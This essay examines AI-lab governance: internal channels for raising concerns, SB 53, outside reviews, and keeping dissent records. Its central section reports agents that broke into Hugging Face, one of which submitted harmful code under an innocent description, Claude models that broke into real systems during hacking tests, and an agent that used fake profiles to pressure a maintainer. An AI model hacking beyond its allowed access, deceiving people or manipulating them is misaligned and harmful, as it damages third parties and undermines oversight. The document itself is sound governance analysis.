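Anthropic staff who think the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously or by name, and can choose who receives the report. The company promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and update the board every quarter, including on reports it couldn't substantiate. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

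In March 2026, Anthropic also published a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. This is sensible, because people often want to know whether something is a problem before they accuse anyone. But an informal concern doesn't trigger an investigation until it becomes a report. If an engineer asks informally, is reassured and drops the matter, the board may see no sign of it. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by counting informal inquiries and giving the board a one-line description of each.

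About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess the quality of the decisions, so they could confirm that the officers received the feedback without confirming that the officers dealt with it.

Reviews of substance have a better track record than the August report suggests. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released Anthropic's pilot report on misalignment with an internal review and an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for severe risks. Anthropic (2025) let both sets of reviewers read the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

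METR later reviewed the part of the February 2026 report about AI systems automating AI research. METR (2026) published both its original review and a version updated in response to planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both is a very good way to keep an objection in its author's terms, because readers can see what the critic thought before the company replied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

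Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and redactions have removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, but it had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz would request one next time. That seems right, particularly since Claude objected to a redaction that outsiders can't assess.

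### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, employees can use the policy to report possible violations of the framework or concerns about how the company is implementing it. That is somewhat broader than Anthropic's channel, because an engineer doesn't have to claim that anyone broke a rule. But whether staff use the policy also depends on what they have seen happen to colleagues, such as the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026.

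Google DeepMind's staff can use the helpline and the protection against retaliation in Google's general code of conduct. The lab's Frontier Safety Framework, at least up to the September 2025 version, did not give researchers who disagree with the internal councils a separate route. A general helpline is a more obvious place to report fraud than to argue that a classifier's threshold is wrong, and the person who answers probably can't judge that argument.

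California's SB 53 sets a minimum for all three companies. A large developer must run the anonymous channel with monthly updates and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone accused in a report. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

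SB 53 protects fewer people than a lab needs to hear from. It covers only employees who work on severe risks, which excludes customer support workers and contractors like the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The danger they report must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't protect someone who warns that withdrawing a model would leave a hospital without a tool it needs, so a lab that also wants to hear that kind of objection has to extend the protection itself.

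### Six days inside OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of a lab so far is the one OpenAI allowed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recently described what such an investigation needs. METR got good access in some respects and none in others.

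| What METR wanted | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model responsible for most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, covering a bit over 90 percent of their activity on the main message board that week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
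| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the internal model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

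All seven questions concern the agents, so the investigators had no mandate to ask whether people at OpenAI had raised concerns and been ignored. The June 27 alert, after which on-call staff advised that a test could continue, fell within the agreed dates, but the questions did not cover how the staff handled it. It would have been enough to add an eighth question asking who expressed concern about these tests before July 19, whom they told, and what reply they received.

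OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Critics have argued that a report on these terms isn't independent, because investigators who embarrass the company may not be invited back. They contrast it with air accident investigations, where the US National Transportation Safety Board has a legal right to the evidence. METR partly concedes the point. It writes that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

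However, METR reports that OpenAI made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond those noted in the text. OpenAI also responded to the investigators' criticism during the work. The original plan gave them two days and about 285 transcripts. When they objected that this was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied roughly a thousand more transcripts.

The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively in submitting harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. This is a good reason for a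 person to read the original messages behind anything important in a review like Claude's.

### "Had anyone warned you?"

Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, has asked Anthropic the question that was missing from the OpenAI investigation. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during hacking tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Casar led a demand for information in August. His first letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) also raised the UK institute's tests, in which an agent created fake profiles to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project.

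Anthropic replied on August 24, and Casar wrote again with a list of questions he thought it hadn't fully answered. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, these included whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident could happen, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three such incidents.

There had been at least four incidents. In its later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explains that its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they contained another break-in, from January. It found the omission just by preparing for the outside review, before METR had examined anything.

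The question about warnings is harder to settle. A person who read a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed the break-ins, since there were only three in about 141,000. They might well have noticed a model reaching the open internet from a test that should have been sealed, and perhaps thought it odd enough to mention. If Anthropic says it has no record of a warning, this could mean that nobody noticed, somebody noticed and kept quiet, or somebody told a colleague who didn't write it down. A company that keeps dissent records and tests them can at least narrow down which of these happened.

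### Candour, lawsuits and box-ticking

People may speak less freely if they know an auditor will read what they said. The US Federal Reserve provides decent evidence for this. In 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman.

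Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the same change in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), using software to analyse what members talked about. They also found more conformity, but less experienced members seemed to prepare better, and the researchers judged that this benefit outweighed the harm. So the worry is justified, even with a five-year delay. A lab can reduce the problem by recording only the final objection and the reply. People could then think aloud, change their minds and say foolish things without anyone reading about it later.

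Delayed access still helps with other problems, such as leaks of a working jailbreak. A board member might see the records within a week and an outside auditor within three months, with a public summary after a year. By then the lab should have fixed the jailbreak, and the emergency will be less painful for the people involved.

Lawyers will worry more about lawsuits, because a note showing that an engineer predicted some harm and that the decider overruled her would help a plaintiff. But keeping no dissent records doesn't remove this risk, because the engineer's messages still exist and a court can order the company to produce them. The decider's reasons may be lost unless somebody writes them down. If the decider had a good reason for keeping a model available, a record of it is probably the company's best defence.

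Other industries protect some reviews by law. American courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to specialised organisations, and most of this material stays out of court, though the patient's original medical records aren't protected. Any protection for labs should likewise cover reviews but not original records, because otherwise a company could hide any awkward fact by attaching it to a review. SB 53 gives much less protection. It exempts incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, but it doesn't generally protect a lab's internal reviews.

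Box-ticking is probably the hardest problem to prevent. If a lab judges managers by how much dissent they record, they will record some even when nobody disagrees. The lab in the audit calculation could expect objections to two or three of its twelve decisions. If its records show exactly one polite objection to every decision, an auditor should be about as suspicious as if they showed none.

An auditor can make padding the dissent log less rewarding by reading a few cases closely instead of counting entries. They might choose three decisions at random and let past objectors nominate two more, including one where somebody opposed a rollback. They can also ask the objectors in private interviews whether they would speak up again. A manager would find it much harder to arrange a convincing answer in an interview than to fill in a form on someone else's behalf.
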